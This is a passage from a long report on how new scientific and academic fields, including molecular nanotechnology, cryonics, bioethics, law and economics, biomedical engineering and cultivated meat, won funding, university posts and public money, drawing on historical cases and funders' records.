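In 1981 Eric Drexler, a young engineer at MIT, published a paper on building things molecule by molecule. As McCray (2005) summarises the plan in *Will Small be Beautiful?*, researchers would design proteins that worked as simple machines, and these would build better machines, which could then make devices to exact atomic specifications. Drexler later called the advanced machines assemblers. An assembler would hold reactive molecules in precise positions so that they bonded only where its designer wanted.

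Five years later Drexler presented the idea to the public in a book, *Engines of Creation*. He imagined assemblers that could build anything without pollution, bring people close to immortality and open up the solar system. He also warned that machines able to copy themselves could threaten life on Earth. With Christine Peterson he founded the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit in Palo Alto, California, to prepare society for such technologies.

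Drexler made the full technical case later. He received his doctorate from MIT in 1991 and published *Nanosystems*, a long book of designs and calculations, in 1992. That June he had no prototype, but he was already telling Al Gore's Senate subcommittee that nanotechnology could become a cleaner way to manufacture things.

Many scientists were scornful of Drexler's ideas, and one critic called them "nanoreligion". The physicist Richard Jones gives a more measured explanation in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* (2011). He says that Drexler had impressive credentials but had never been part of any of the relevant scientific communities. Jones also thinks *Engines of Creation* offered few specific details that a laboratory could turn into a research programme.

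Jones took part in these arguments, but he criticizes both sides. He points out that scientists largely did not examine the details of Drexler's technical work.

One famous experiment did seem to support Drexler. In 1990, IBM researchers reported using a microscope with an extremely fine tip to push 35 xenon atoms into the shape of the company's initials. But Jones says other scientists found this difficult to build on, and that moving single atoms this way still had almost no practical use two decades later.

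### A government programme under the same name

Mihail Roco, a mechanical engineer at the National Science Foundation, turned nanotechnology into a large public programme. According to McCray, Roco wanted to strip the subject of its exaggerated claims. In 1997, when federal agencies were already spending $115 million a year on research at the scale of molecules, he helped organise a workshop on it. In March 1999 he asked the White House for about $500 million. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, and by 2004 the government was spending nearly $1 billion a year.

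The Initiative paid for new materials, electronics and sensors with parts up to 100 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), but not for assemblers. Its promoters still repeated some of Drexler's promises. In 1998 Clinton's science adviser told Congress about manufactured objects that might repair themselves, an idea McCray traces directly to Drexler's writings.

McCray credits Drexler and his allies with bringing nanotechnology to the attention of policymakers. But only researchers in neighbouring fields could meet the demand this created. When the money arrived, chemists and materials scientists had laboratories, students and experiments ready, while Drexler's supporters mostly had designs.

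In *Nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler accused the leaders of a "funding coalition" of narrowing the word to exclude the vision it came from. Jones thinks this kind of account is too simple. The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi had used the word in 1974 for very precise machining, and the sciences that shared the money were well developed before anyone called them nanotechnology. Both men may be right, because Drexler's ideas probably helped these scientists get funding for research they could have done without his ideas.

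### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Drexler's most damaging critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon and had testified for the Initiative in Congress. Smalley was the sort of eminent chemist the subject needed, and he later told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own journey in nanotechnology. But he came to believe that the book's central idea was impossible.

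In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, Smalley argued that a machine placing atoms one at a time would need several tiny fingers around each reaction. He said the fingers, being made of atoms, would be too fat to fit, and the atoms they carried would stick to them. Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003, and the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the whole exchange that December. Baum (2003) introduces it in *Nanotechnology*.

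Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. He said an assembler would position whole molecules, as enzymes do in living cells, and the atoms in each molecule would stay in place because they were already attached to one another. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, and that nothing that works only in water can make steel or a crystal of silicon. If Drexler had in mind a chemistry that was as exact as an enzyme's but needed no water, Smalley wrote, he should explain it.

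Drexler said he was proposing a factory that would use tiny conveyors and positioning devices instead of liquid. He argued that this would prevent most unwanted reactions, because molecules would meet only the partners their designer had chosen. Smalley replied that a robot arm pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He had seen no convincing argument that more than a few reactions would work reliably.

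Drexler was right that Smalley had first attacked a device that Drexler had not proposed. But Smalley's last question was fair, and it was Drexler's job to answer it with specific reactions that chemists could try. They could not settle the matter by letter without experimental results.

Smalley also worried that frightening stories would cost nanotechnology its public support. He ended by describing a visit to some Houston schools, where nearly half of the best student essays assumed that self-copying robots were possible. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. The Foresight Institute was no more conciliatory. Its announcement of the exchange, *Nobel Winner Smalley Responds to Drexler's Challenge*, carried the subheading "Fails to Defend National Nanotech Policy".

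Journalists helped sharpen the quarrel. Kaplan and Radin (2011) argue in *Bounding an emerging technology* that Drexler and Smalley were both doing boundary work, and that magazines used the two men to turn a complicated set of uncertainties into two opposed camps.

### Cryonics and the cryobiologists

Cryobiologists, who study how cells, tissues and organs survive freezing, were the natural allies of cryonics. Most of the insider detail about their split with cryonicists comes from Mike Darwin's *Cold War* (1991). Darwin was a leading cryonicist and describes himself as one of the "generals" in the conflict, so his account may be biased.

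Relations between cryonicists and cryobiologists were quite good at first. In 1968 the cryobiologist Arthur Rowe gave practical advice by telephone to a group about to freeze its first patient. As late as March 1969, five cryobiologists sat on a scientific advisory council for cryonics societies. Within about a year, colleagues had pressed all five to resign. Stronger measures followed, and the evidence for them varies.

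| Measure | When | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to boycott a company that made storage vessels for frozen bodies | Around 1980 | An unnamed manager at the company, speaking to Darwin |
| Letter asking California's funeral regulator to investigate cryonics groups | April 1980 | The letter itself, which a cryonicist obtained under a freedom of information law |
| By-law allowing the Society for Cryobiology to refuse or expel people who promote freezing the dead | September 1982 | The published text and a count of the members' vote |
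| Refusal to publish summaries of two studies by cryonicists | June 1985 | Board minutes, as Darwin quotes them |

*Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics* (2010), a collection of documents copied from the website of the cryonics organisation Alcor, reports that 46 percent of the Society's roughly 395 members voted, and 92 percent of those voters approved the new by-laws. Slightly more approved a statement calling the freezing of bodies "an act of faith, not science". Earlier drafts had said that cryonics bordered on fraud, but the Society dropped the accusation after Darwin threatened to sue.

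The Society removed the by-law in December 2017. In a new statement the following year, it was only slightly more favorable to cryonics, calling it "an act of speculation or hope, not science".

Cryobiologists had understandable reasons to keep their distance from cryonics. The public often confused the two subjects, and cryonics groups were charging customers for a procedure that nobody knew how to reverse. A director of the Society worried in a letter to its lawyer that being linked to cryonics would damage members' careers and drive some of them away. Several cryobiologists told cryonicists that their objections would end if the groups stopped freezing people and paid for basic research instead.

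In 1974 Jerome Sherman, a friendly cryobiologist, proposed research to test and improve the cryonicists' methods, but they couldn't afford it. According to Darwin, some veterans of the movement believe that a decent research budget would have bought the cryobiologists' support, or at least their silence. That may be wishful thinking, but testing it would have been cheap. Both groups wanted to freeze an organ without destroying it, and a funder could have paid for that work without asking anyone to endorse cryonics.

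### Hostility or weak science?

Muehlhauser suspects that three things held both subjects back:

1. Their advocates sought popular attention before they had done much scientific work. This annoyed scientists next door, some of whom wrongly assumed that the attention was bringing in large sums of money.
2. Advocates were dismissive of the neighbouring fields, which were their best source of recruits and funds.
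3. The neighbours responded with boundary work.

He is very unsure that any of this mattered. The slow growth may simply reflect doubts about whether assemblers and revival from freezing are possible.

Some of his suspicions fit the record better than others. Publicity before results can't by itself stop a field from forming, since lab-grown meat had plenty of it and still became one. Cryonicists' disparagement of their critics seems to have come too late to explain the first hostility to cryonics. Darwin says that cryonicists answered their critics mildly until the mid-1970s, years after the advisers came under pressure to resign, though he is not a neutral judge of his own side. The boundary work certainly happened, but it is unclear how much growth it prevented.

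An independent review of assemblers would have helped to answer it. Drexler asked for one in his letters to Smalley, and a draft of Congress's 2003 nanotechnology bill called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The New Atlantis, a magazine sympathetic to Drexler, reports that the study in the final version covered only "molecular self-assembly", which chemists had already achieved. An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, admitted that it had approached a senator's staff to have the original study removed. Hostility would look like the main cause if reviewers had found a promising first step and funders had still declined to fund it, but if reviewers had found none, the neighbouring fields would have been right.

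A second test is whether the subject advanced where hostile neighbouring fields had little power. Private donors kept both subjects going, yet assembler research still had no prototype when Snodin and Kinniment studied it. This suggests that assemblers weren't very feasible, but it isn't conclusive, because donors can't easily use money to persuade a young chemist to join a subject that her professors laugh at.

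Comparing how reviewers treat similar work with and without the unwelcome label would also help. The two summaries that the Society for Cryobiology refused in 1985 come close to such a comparison. They described experiments on cooling dogs and replacing their blood, and had nothing to do with cryonics. By Darwin's account, the presentation went well, and the Society's president and treasurer defended the work. The researchers even agreed to leave out their affiliations and sources of money. The board still voted ten to none, with one abstention, that publication would harm the Society. So boundary work kept out research that some of the Society's officers thought sound. It would take many more such cases to show that boundary work held back the whole subject.

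Weak feasibility probably explains most of the stall in both subjects. A newcomer to either had no experiment that would bring the main goal visibly closer within a single grant, and that would have put off recruits even without the hostility. The hostility was harmful because it made it harder to settle whether the goals were feasible. A small funder in the 1990s might have done more good by paying a sceptical chemist to test one of Drexler's proposed reactions than by paying for another conference of people who already agreed with him.

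### Ground that doctors left empty

Bioethics also entered an established profession's territory, and succeeded quickly. Muehlhauser estimates that its early funders spent $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. The Rockefeller Foundation helped start the Hastings Center, a research institute that soon published the field's leading journal. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute at Georgetown University. Within three years, the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. The government's National Endowment for the Humanities also contributed.

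The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, argues that American doctors had left a gap in medical ethics. From 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association expected each doctor to interpret its ethical principles alone. Then heart transplants, research scandals and disputes over dying patients raised questions that courts and government commissions had to answer. The courts and commissions turned to the philosophers, theologians and lawyers who had been studying these questions full-time.

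Medical schools had left the same gap. The 1972 survey found no required courses in medical ethics. Fifteen schools admitted to teaching none, and 56 said they touched on it in other courses. Without required courses, there was no market for textbooks. By 1984, 84 percent of schools required a course, and the available textbook was *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which staff at the Georgetown institute had written. Many doctors resented the newcomers, but their students were now learning ethics in the bioethicists' terms.

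Unlike assemblers, bioethics did not have to be proven to work. Comparing bioethics in the United States and Europe gives better evidence that neighbouring fields matter, because the subject was the same in both places. The new medical technologies were just as disruptive in Europe, but medical societies there had kept their authority over ethics, and Baker says that bioethicists remained second-tier experts. In the Netherlands, for example, the national medical association negotiated rules on euthanasia with the legal authorities without involving bioethicists in any major decision.

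A funder can look for a gap like this before spending much money. The 1972 survey showed that American medical schools were barely teaching the subject, but a reader could not have predicted from it that doctors would let people outside their profession write the textbook.

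## Winning permanent university posts

Once American medical schools required a course in ethics, they had to employ somebody to teach it every year. A research grant doesn't oblige a university to keep anyone on. A scientist who depends on grants to work in a new subject has to win another every few years, and one rejection may send them back to an older subject with more jobs. A professor with a permanent post can lose a grant and continue to teach and take on students.

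Few small funders can pay a professor's salary for thirty years, so they have to persuade universities to do it. The best-documented attempt was in law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to explain laws and suggest better ones. In the 1950s and 1960s it was a niche subject at Chicago and Yale, but by the late 1980s it was an established part of American legal education. In *Henry Manne, Pareto in the Pines*, Gindis and Medema (2026) credit much of this change to one organiser, Henry Manne, a law professor who had also studied economics.

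### Retraining professors who already had posts

Manne's first attempt failed. In 1965 he persuaded the national associations of law schools and economists to form a joint committee, and recruited Ronald Coase and George Stigler, who both later won Nobel Prizes. Gindis and Medema (2025), in *Henry Manne’s Struggle to Institutionalize Law and Economics*, report that the committee finished only one project, a study of liability for faulty products, which it discussed at a one-day meeting in 1969. The committee had no money for a second meeting, and neither association cared much about it. Manne had turned to other work long before the committee ended in 1975. He had learned that he needed regular funding and an organisation he could control.

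In 1971 Henry Manne started a summer school at the University of Rochester that taught economics to law professors. To attract good ones, he paid each of them $1,000 (roughly $8,000 today) plus expenses and "some very fancy meals", as he recalled in a memoir quoted in *Law and Economics 2.0* (Parloff, 2008). More than 1,000 professors eventually took his two-week courses, which also taught law to economists. Even if he had paid all of them $1,000, the payments would have totaled little more than $1 million.

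The courses taught professors who already had permanent posts and created no new ones. A law professor could then use economics in an existing class on contracts or accidents without asking the dean for anything. Training existing professors is probably the cheapest way to get a new subject taught by people in permanent posts, though attendance figures don't show how many professors changed what they taught.

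Manne also taught federal judges. He hoped 25 would come to the first course, in Florida in November 1976, and 19 did. *The Manne Programs in Economics for Federal Judges* (Butler 1999) reports that about 40 percent of sitting federal judges had attended by 1990. Butler, who had worked for Manne and played golf with him, admits that being objective will be difficult.

Judges could make law and economics respectable, even though they don't appoint professors. Mayeux (2014), in *Three Ways of Explaining the Rise of “Law and Economics”*, quotes the political scientist Steven Teles, who argues that if judges took the field's ideas seriously, "they could not be crazy and irresponsible".

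The judges' course also drew criticism. In January 1980 a front-page article in *The Washington Post* reported that big corporations were paying for it. That August a committee of judges decided that judges could attend such courses unless the sponsor was likely to be in litigation on a related subject.

The critics had reason to worry about influence. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) compared individual judges' decisions before and after the course and found that, after attending, judges used more economic language, ruled against regulators more often and gave harsher criminal sentences. This is unusually good evidence that two weeks of teaching can change how established professionals work. It also shows why outsiders may distrust a donor who pays for the teaching.

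### Fellows whom law schools could hire

Manne's Olin fellowships, funded by the Olin Foundation, let economics students take a law degree. According to Muehlhauser, 16 of the 33 fellows found academic posts, mostly in law schools. They had a large advantage over New Harvest's fellows because law schools already looked for people with their degree, so universities didn't have to create a new kind of job for them.

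Manne sometimes arranged the jobs himself. Butler, an Olin fellow, got his first teaching post at George Mason University's law school, where Manne had become dean. So some of the 16 posts may be weak evidence of demand from other universities.

### The Olin Foundation goes to the elite schools

The John M. Olin Foundation, founded by a businessman with strong free-market views, made its first law and economics grant in 1974. The grant was $100,000 for Manne's new centre at the University of Miami, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Linking Law and Economics*. In the early 1980s the Foundation began paying for programmes and centres at the most prestigious law schools. Its staff expected other schools to feel they had to cover the subject too.

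Harvard's programme began with a $900,000 Olin grant. The Harvard Crimson's *New Program Ties Ec and Law* reports that the law school had offered courses and seminars in the subject for years, and that the grant combined them into a formal programme. The director, Steven Shavell, said that similar programmes at Yale, Stanford and Chicago were one factor in Harvard's decision.

Between 1986 and 1989, Olin-funded programmes followed at Pennsylvania, Stanford, Berkeley, Virginia, Columbia, Duke, Georgetown and Toronto. Olin and other conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million to law and economics from 1985 to 1989, or about $890,000 a year. From 1977 to 2002, Olin alone spent more than $68 million, according to Philanthropy Roundtable. That averages about $2.6 million a year, which some small funders could afford.

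The eight later programmes, usually cited as evidence that rival schools imitated one another, are not very strong evidence because Olin funded them too. By Shavell's account, Stanford already had a programme before the Olin-funded one. The teaching that schools paid for themselves is better evidence. In 1999 the director of Manne's old centre wrote to Butler that every top law school had some teachers in the law and economics tradition. In 2014 Mayeux wrote that every American law degree included some of the subject in its core required classes. Law schools didn't need a separate required course, because teachers had put economics into the courses that students already had to take.

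Before closing as planned in 2005, Olin gave some of its centres large final grants. It gave $10 million to Harvard Law School (2003), the largest foundation grant in the school's history. Stanford received $3 million, and Stanford Law School's *Law and Economics Program Receives $3 Million Gift* lists former students then teaching at Columbia, Cornell, Harvard and other universities. More than twenty years later, Olin's gifts still help fund summer research grants of up to $9,500 for students, according to Stanford Law School's *2025-26 Research Grants and Fellowship Support*. The scholarly association for law and economics held its *Thirty-Sixth Annual Meeting* (2026) in Chicago in May.

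### Why law was an easy case

A young professor who switched to law and economics could soon have enough publications for promotion. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, remembered writing articles that went from first idea to acceptance by a major law review in four days. He said he got tenure for pointing out, in bankruptcy law, that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. Someone who switched to mosquito genetics in 1990 needed insects, equipment and several years to produce results.

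The subject also suited its donors. Mayeux explains that conservative foundations saw it as a powerful critique of government intervention in the economy and as a way into elite law schools. Many of its leading scholars were liberals, but the donors evidently liked enough of the research to keep funding it for decades. Muehlhauser makes a similar point about free-market economics in general, and warns that the methods used to promote it may work less well for ideas that don't benefit rich backers. A funder whose subject annoys businesses, or doesn't interest them, could run a summer school like Manne's but couldn't raise money from the same donors.

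Law schools were receptive too. Gindis and Medema argue that Manne would have failed without widespread demand for social science in legal education. A rival movement, law and society, offered sociology instead but never became well established in law schools. Manne's methods helped, but this combination of quick publications, loyal donors and receptive schools is rare, and new posts in the sciences have usually cost more.

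### Six centres for cognitive neuroscience

Cognitive neuroscience studies how the brain produces abilities such as perception, memory and language. In the 1980s much of this work fell outside the usual research of both psychologists, who studied the mind, and neurobiologists, who studied nerve cells. In 1989 the James S. McDonnell Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts set aside $12 million for a three-year programme to bring the two groups together.

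Pennisi reports in *Two Foundations Collaborate On Cognitive Neuroscience* that more than a dozen universities competed and that six institutions were to receive $1.2 million each over the three years, or $7.2 million in total. The competition itself probably did some good, because psychologists and neurobiologists at every applicant had to write a joint plan. Dupont reports in *New Funding For Cognitive Neuroscience* that another main aim was to support excellent postdoctoral researchers who had trouble finding money elsewhere.

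The winners included Dartmouth, Johns Hopkins, the University of Arizona and a group of neighbouring institutions in La Jolla, California. The La Jolla centre let students at each institution work with senior researchers at the others, according to the Los Angeles Times' *La Jolla Institutions to Create Brain Research Center*. Connecting existing professors was a sensible use of $400,000 a year, which could not have paid for many new ones.

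A centre is less secure than a permanent post because it can leave with its director. Dartmouth won the programme's first centre grant under Michael Gazzaniga. When he moved to the University of California, Davis, he started a programme there, and in 1993 the James S. McDonnell Foundation renewed the grant at Davis with $480,000. Manne's centre moved with him twice, from Miami to Emory University in 1980 and to George Mason in 1986. Such moves suit a funder who is backing a person, but they may leave the first university with very little.

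Cognitive neuroscience has lasted as a field and is now an ordinary part of psychology and neuroscience departments. Nobody seems to have published a count of posts from before and after the programme, so it is hard to say how many it created. Functional MRI, which shows activity in a living human brain, also arrived in the early 1990s and would have drawn universities to the subject anyway. The foundations probably helped some universities to organise sooner and supported young researchers who were ready when the scanners arrived.

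### What $700 million can buy

The Whitaker Foundation, which had far more money, concentrated on biomedical engineering, the use of engineering to solve medical problems. Uncas Whitaker, an engineer who made a fortune from electrical connectors, left the foundation money when he died in 1975. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Biomedical Engineering Willed into Existence*, the NIH regarded such work as engineering and the NSF regarded it as medicine, so each expected the other to pay for it.

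In 1991 the Foundation's governing committee decided that the Foundation would spend all its money and close in 2006. The Foundation's yearly spending then rose from $14 million to between $60 million and $70 million, according to The Scientist's *Whitaker Uses Endowment to Advance Healing*. In 2003 it spent $62 million on the field, almost as much as Olin spent on law and economics in 25 years.

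The Foundation paid for both people and institutions. *BME education after Whitaker*, a presentation from shortly before the closure, reports more than 1,300 research grants to young faculty and more than 400 graduate fellowships. The research grants supported new professors until they could win public funding. Peter Ma, who was developing materials for growing cartilage, told Bloom (*A catalyst of the bioengineering field plans its farewell*, 2005) that he had not been ready to compete for NIH funding when he received his grant.

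Larger awards went to universities that agreed to hire people and start degrees:

- The University of Wisconsin received $1 million in 1997 towards two new faculty members, fellowships, a teaching laboratory and new degrees. University of Wisconsin–Madison describes a master's degree that students could finish one year after their first degree.
- Michigan received $3 million as it created a department and a research centre. It was one of only eight universities to win that kind of award since 1989, according to the University of Michigan's *$3 million for biomedical engineering department, research center*.
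- Boston University received $14 million in 2001 and added $18 million of its own. Boston University's *A Milestone for Biomedical Engineering* reports that it hired 12 new faculty.

The United States had 22 biomedical engineering departments in the early 1990s, and Philanthropy Roundtable later counted 80. Bloom reports that the number only doubled. If the larger increase is right, the Foundation spent about $12 million for each additional department, although that money also paid for fellowships, research and 13 buildings.

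The Foundation can't take credit for every new department. Duke University's *Our History* shows that Duke had one by 1971, before the Foundation existed, and that NIH money had encouraged the university to start teaching the subject. So public agencies helped a little more than Whitaker's admirers suggest. The presentation itself lists new technology, better knowledge of biology and student interest as other causes of the field's growth. But universities rarely set up dozens of departments in fifteen years without a strong incentive, and Whitaker's offers gave them one.

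When the Foundation closed, the departments and their degrees remained. The main loss was the grants for new faculty, as the presentation had predicted. Professors still needed grants because a permanent post protects their salary but doesn't pay for a laboratory. The NIH had opened a bioengineering institute in 2002, with a budget of nearly $297 million by 2006, but the Washington Examiner's *Scientists lose funding opportunities with closing of Whitaker Foundation* reports fears that money there was already tight.

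### Which posts to pay for

An elite university gives a new subject prestige, and its graduates are more likely to become professors elsewhere. But such a university has many donors to choose from and little reason to let a small one shape a programme. In 1973 Manne turned down Yale for Miami, where he could run a centre as he liked. In a 2009 post on the blog Crooked Timber, the political scientist Henry Farrell contrasts two ways law and economics became established: through Olin's programmes inside many law schools, and through Manne's rebuilding of one school, George Mason, around his own views.

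A small funder usually does better to start with a willing university than an elite one, because the people there will do the work. Olin went to the elite schools only after Manne had spent a decade training professors, and by then the schools had plausible candidates to appoint. An elite school is worth approaching first if it already has someone who wants to lead the programme.

The funder also has to decide whether to endow a chair or pay start-up money. An endowment that pays out 4.5 percent a year needs about $5.6 million to support a professor who costs $250,000 a year. That could be a small foundation's entire annual budget, and when the first professor retires, the university may choose a successor whose work only loosely fits the chair's title. Start-up money covers a new professor's early costs, on condition that the university commits to paying a permanent salary. The same sum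 can fund many more posts this way. But the funder may end up paying for an appointment the university had already planned, so it should ask to see the university's hiring plans. It should also get the promise of a permanent salary in writing.

A new department can hire its own staff, promote them and design its own degrees, without asking colleagues who may think the subject unimportant. It also needs space, administrators and a steady supply of students. Biomedical engineering could fill a department because undergraduates wanted the degree and most of them could expect jobs in industry. Law and economics never needed its own department, because law schools already had plenty of students and could teach its ideas in their existing courses.

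For most subjects, a funder with a few million dollars a year can realistically create posts only inside existing departments. Two or three posts at the same university are safer than one, because when a lone professor leaves, the department may hire someone in a different specialty. Appointments in more than one department can also help. Boston University gave its 12 new biomedical engineers secondary appointments in eight other departments, which gave students elsewhere in the university a way into the field.

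## Moving from gifts to public money

Even professors with permanent posts need new money for their laboratories every few years. A small funder can't provide it indefinitely, so a public agency usually has to take over. Agencies are cautious about new subjects. Their reviewers choose between many applications and want preliminary data, which are early results suggesting that the idea will work and that the applicants can do the experiments. A seed grant can pay for the work needed to get these results before an agency will fund the research.

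Donors paid for some of the first university research on cultivated meat, which is grown from cells, after 2015. But investors began funding the field before most public agencies did, and they spent far more.

### From one student to a federal institute

Tufts University went from a single New Harvest student to a $10 million federal grant in five years. In *Funding*, researchers at the Tufts University Center for Cellular Agriculture thank donors who gave before the subject was "eligible for any kind of grants", and list the later grants and who made them.

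| Start | Source | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | New Harvest | Fellowships for several of the first doctoral students |
| March 2020 | Merck, a company | A bioreactor (a tank for growing cells) made with textiles |
| February 2021 | ARPA-E, the federal agency for speculative energy research, through the company Mori | Tests of two new bioreactor designs, with data on costs, energy use and emissions |
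| September 2021 | US Department of Agriculture (USDA) | The National Institute for Cellular Agriculture |
| November 2021 | NASA | Insect cells as food for long space missions |
| December 2023 | USDA | Training for three doctoral students |

The ARPA-E project was partly meant to produce the kind of data other funders ask for. But it began only seven months before the USDA grant, so most of the evidence in the USDA application probably came from the students' work and from David Kaplan's earlier research in medical tissue engineering. Reviewers would have considered Kaplan's reputation too, so it is hard to say how much the students' results mattered.

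The USDA had no programme for cultivated meat. The grant was part of $146 million for sustainable farming from the country's largest competitive programme in agricultural science, according to New Food Magazine's *USDA hands out funding for National Institute for Cellular Agriculture* (2021). Tufts fitted its proposal to the agency's concerns. The official title refers to making American food systems more sustainable and resilient, and doesn't mention meat or cells. The project covers consumer attitudes, environmental effects and training as well as biology. Seven other universities take part, according to the Tufts University Center for Cellular Agriculture's *NICA*.

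The Good Food Institute (2021) called the grant the USDA's first investment in cultivated meat. The grant was about three times the total New Harvest had awarded in grants by the following spring.

### The Good Food Institute's grants

The nonprofit Good Food Institute (GFI) supports cultivated meat, plant-based meat, and fermentation, which uses microbes to make food. It began making competitive research grants in 2019 with $3 million from two donors. Rees Clayton reports in *GFI awards $3M in funding to 14 scientists* that GFI received 66 proposals from 18 countries. The 14 winners, some of whom worked on plant-based meat, received an average of about $214,000, roughly three times New Harvest's average grant.

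By mid-2026 the Good Food Institute (GFI) had made 141 grants in 26 countries, worth more than $27 million, or a little under $4 million a year for all three kinds of protein. GFI asks for open-access research, so anyone can read and use the results. This matters more in cultivated meat than in most subjects because companies do so much of the work in private.

One of the programme's three aims is to attract further funding, so in 2026 GFI paid eight teams in the United States and Canada to prepare large applications to other funders. The teams were to show that their research was feasible and that other people wanted it. This is a sensible use of a small budget, because a big application takes months of work that research grants rarely cover. GFI doesn't seem to have published the total follow-on funding its grantees have won, which would be the best test of the programme.

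GFI also lobbies governments for research money. Its president, Bruce Friedrich, mostly argues from food security. At an event at Tufts in January 2026, he said governments were funding the science to protect their food supplies, not really for the climate or biodiversity (FoodNavigator, *Cellular ag moves beyond the startup phase*, 2026). In *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic* (2026), Friedrich recalls a dinner in Washington in March 2025 where more than 60 political guests, including members of Congress from both parties, ate cultivated meatballs and salmon.

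It is hard to tell how much the lobbying achieved, since governments worry about food supplies anyway. A clearer case is the Brazilian state of Paraná, where the state research foundation and GFI's Brazilian branch jointly funded a call for proposals on alternative proteins. Two of the four winning projects are about cultivated meat. A joint call gets a public agency to advertise the subject and review applications in it, while the donor pays only part of the cost.

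### Was there a handover?

The USDA's grant to Tufts ended in August 2026. Neither side seems to have announced a renewal, and it isn't clear whether Tufts asked for one. The department's smaller grant, for the three doctoral students, runs until December 2028.

Tufts needed its federal funding renewed at a bad time. In 2025 the National Science Foundation made 25 percent fewer new grants than the year before. The Good Food Institute's *2026 State of Global Policy* (2026) found that the federal government announced only $6 million in new research funding for all alternative proteins that year. Five years of federal support had helped Tufts build a centre but had not led to regular federal funding.

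Some state money has arrived instead. Garcia (2026) reports that MassTech, a Massachusetts public agency, funded a new innovation hub at Tufts, where researchers and companies will share laboratories. *Tufts Launches Food Innovation Hub to support cellular agriculture, bioprocessing and scale-up* (Protein Production Technology, 2026) reports that Tufts put in $4.6 million and planned to open the 17,000-square-foot building in autumn 2026. The hub should help people who already have research money, but it doesn't pay for students.

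The largest new backer of university research is another donor, the Bezos Earth Fund. Kaplan told the audience at Tufts that it had committed roughly $100 million over two years to three centres, at North Carolina State University, Imperial College London and the National University of Singapore. This is almost four times what GFI has given in grants since 2019, though the centres also study other proteins. The commitment gives the field more money but doesn't move it to public funding, and because the three centres depend on one donor, they could all lose their money at once.

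Public funding looks much stronger in GFI's worldwide figures. In its 2021 report, GFI counted about $700 million in government investment in alternative proteins, from 16 countries. By 2025 the total had reached at least $2.5 billion, from at least 33 countries.

Nobody seems to know how much of the $2.5 billion is for cultivated meat or how much is for research, and GFI publishes no separate total for either. In Israel, for example, the national innovation agency spent about $15.5 million on alternative proteins in 2025, but GFI could not find out the cultivated share. The $2.5 billion covers business grants and factories as well as science, and governments increasingly offer loans too. Fermentation was the most common choice worldwide. Governments in Europe and the Americas put more into plant-based protein than into cultivated meat, while Asian and Pacific governments were keener on cultivated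 meat.

The total is also cumulative, so it can only rise. GFI has decided to stop publishing a single annual figure, because governments now often fund food as part of a much broader biotechnology plan. The $2.5 billion is good evidence of government interest in new proteins, but it provides little information about university research on cultivated meat.

Lists of individual projects are more useful. The Good Food Institute's *2026 State of the Industry report* (2026) counts 21 new research projects on cultivated meat in South Korea in 2025, funded by seven ministries and agencies. Public research funders in the Netherlands, Germany and Norway also supported university work on cultivated meat that year. California set aside $1 million for the centre at UC Davis. Most of these sums are small, but they come from many bodies that are independent of GFI and New Harvest.

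### Investors got there first

Entrepreneurs founded three cultivated meat companies in 2015. Ten years later there were more than 140, and investors had put $3.4 billion into the sector since 2016. That was more than 120 times what GFI had spent on research grants for all three kinds of protein. Investors also started funding the sector before the USDA, which made its first grant in 2021.

Most of this money arrived before 2024, and investment has since collapsed.

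| Period | Raised by cultivated meat companies | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2023 | About $3.2 billion | About $400 million |
| 2024 | $144 million | $144 million |
| 2025 | $73.9 million | $73.9 million |

Even the 2025 figure depended on a late recovery. Green Queen's *Alternative Protein Funding Down by 20% in 2025* reports that $38 million of it came in the last three months of the year.

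Investors paid for things no seed funder could have afforded. Vow, an Australian company, now grows quail cells in a 20,000-litre tank. Over a decade, companies and their suppliers helped cut the cost of growth media by more than 99 percent.

A start-up has good reason to keep its cells and recipes secret, because they are often its most valuable property. GFI says that university laboratories therefore often have to "start from scratch". Many still can't get the cheap, food-grade media that companies use. Well-funded companies also competed to hire students trained with charitable money. An official who sees billions of dollars going into a subject may reasonably conclude that it doesn't need public money.

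When investors lost interest, companies began to close. Believer Meats had built a plant in North Carolina that could have produced more than 10,000 tons a year, which would have made it the largest in the world. Federal inspectors cleared the company to start work there in late 2025, but it filed for bankruptcy within weeks. The plant had cost about $154 million, only 11 percent over budget, so construction overruns probably weren't the main problem. Meatable, a Dutch company that grew pork, beef and lamb, also closed in 2025. GFI's count of specialised companies fell from 155 to 142 that year, partly because of mergers.

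Laws against cultivated meat make the subject a riskier choice for students who hope to work in industry, even though the laws mainly restrict sales and not university research. Florida and Alabama banned sales in 2024. Mississippi, Montana and Nebraska followed in 2025, while Indiana and Texas suspended sales for two years. Seven other states considered bans and declined. A federal appeals court has since upheld Florida's law, and Protein Report's *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge* (2026) predicts that the ruling will encourage more states to pass bans. Italy and Hungary also have bans.

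### Saving what closed companies learned

When a secretive company closes, its results may disappear. The next company may then have to repeat work that can take years and cost millions of dollars, such as developing a line of cells that keeps growing in the laboratory.

GFI has shown that a charity can prevent some of this waste. SCiFi Foods, an American company working on beef, was close to shutting down in 2024. GFI acquired eight of its cell lines and arranged for Tufts to share them with other researchers. These lines are the first publicly available cow cells that can grow while floating freely in liquid, which makes them much easier to grow in large tanks. Andrew Stout of Tufts, who led the work on the cell bank, told Protein Production Technology that there would be "very few restrictions on use". GFI also acquired and published some of SCiFi's recipes for growth media.

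New Harvest's *The Knowledge Stewardship Initiative* (2026) offers something similar for data. It works in three steps:

1. The people closing a company sign a standard agreement and donate its data to New Harvest.
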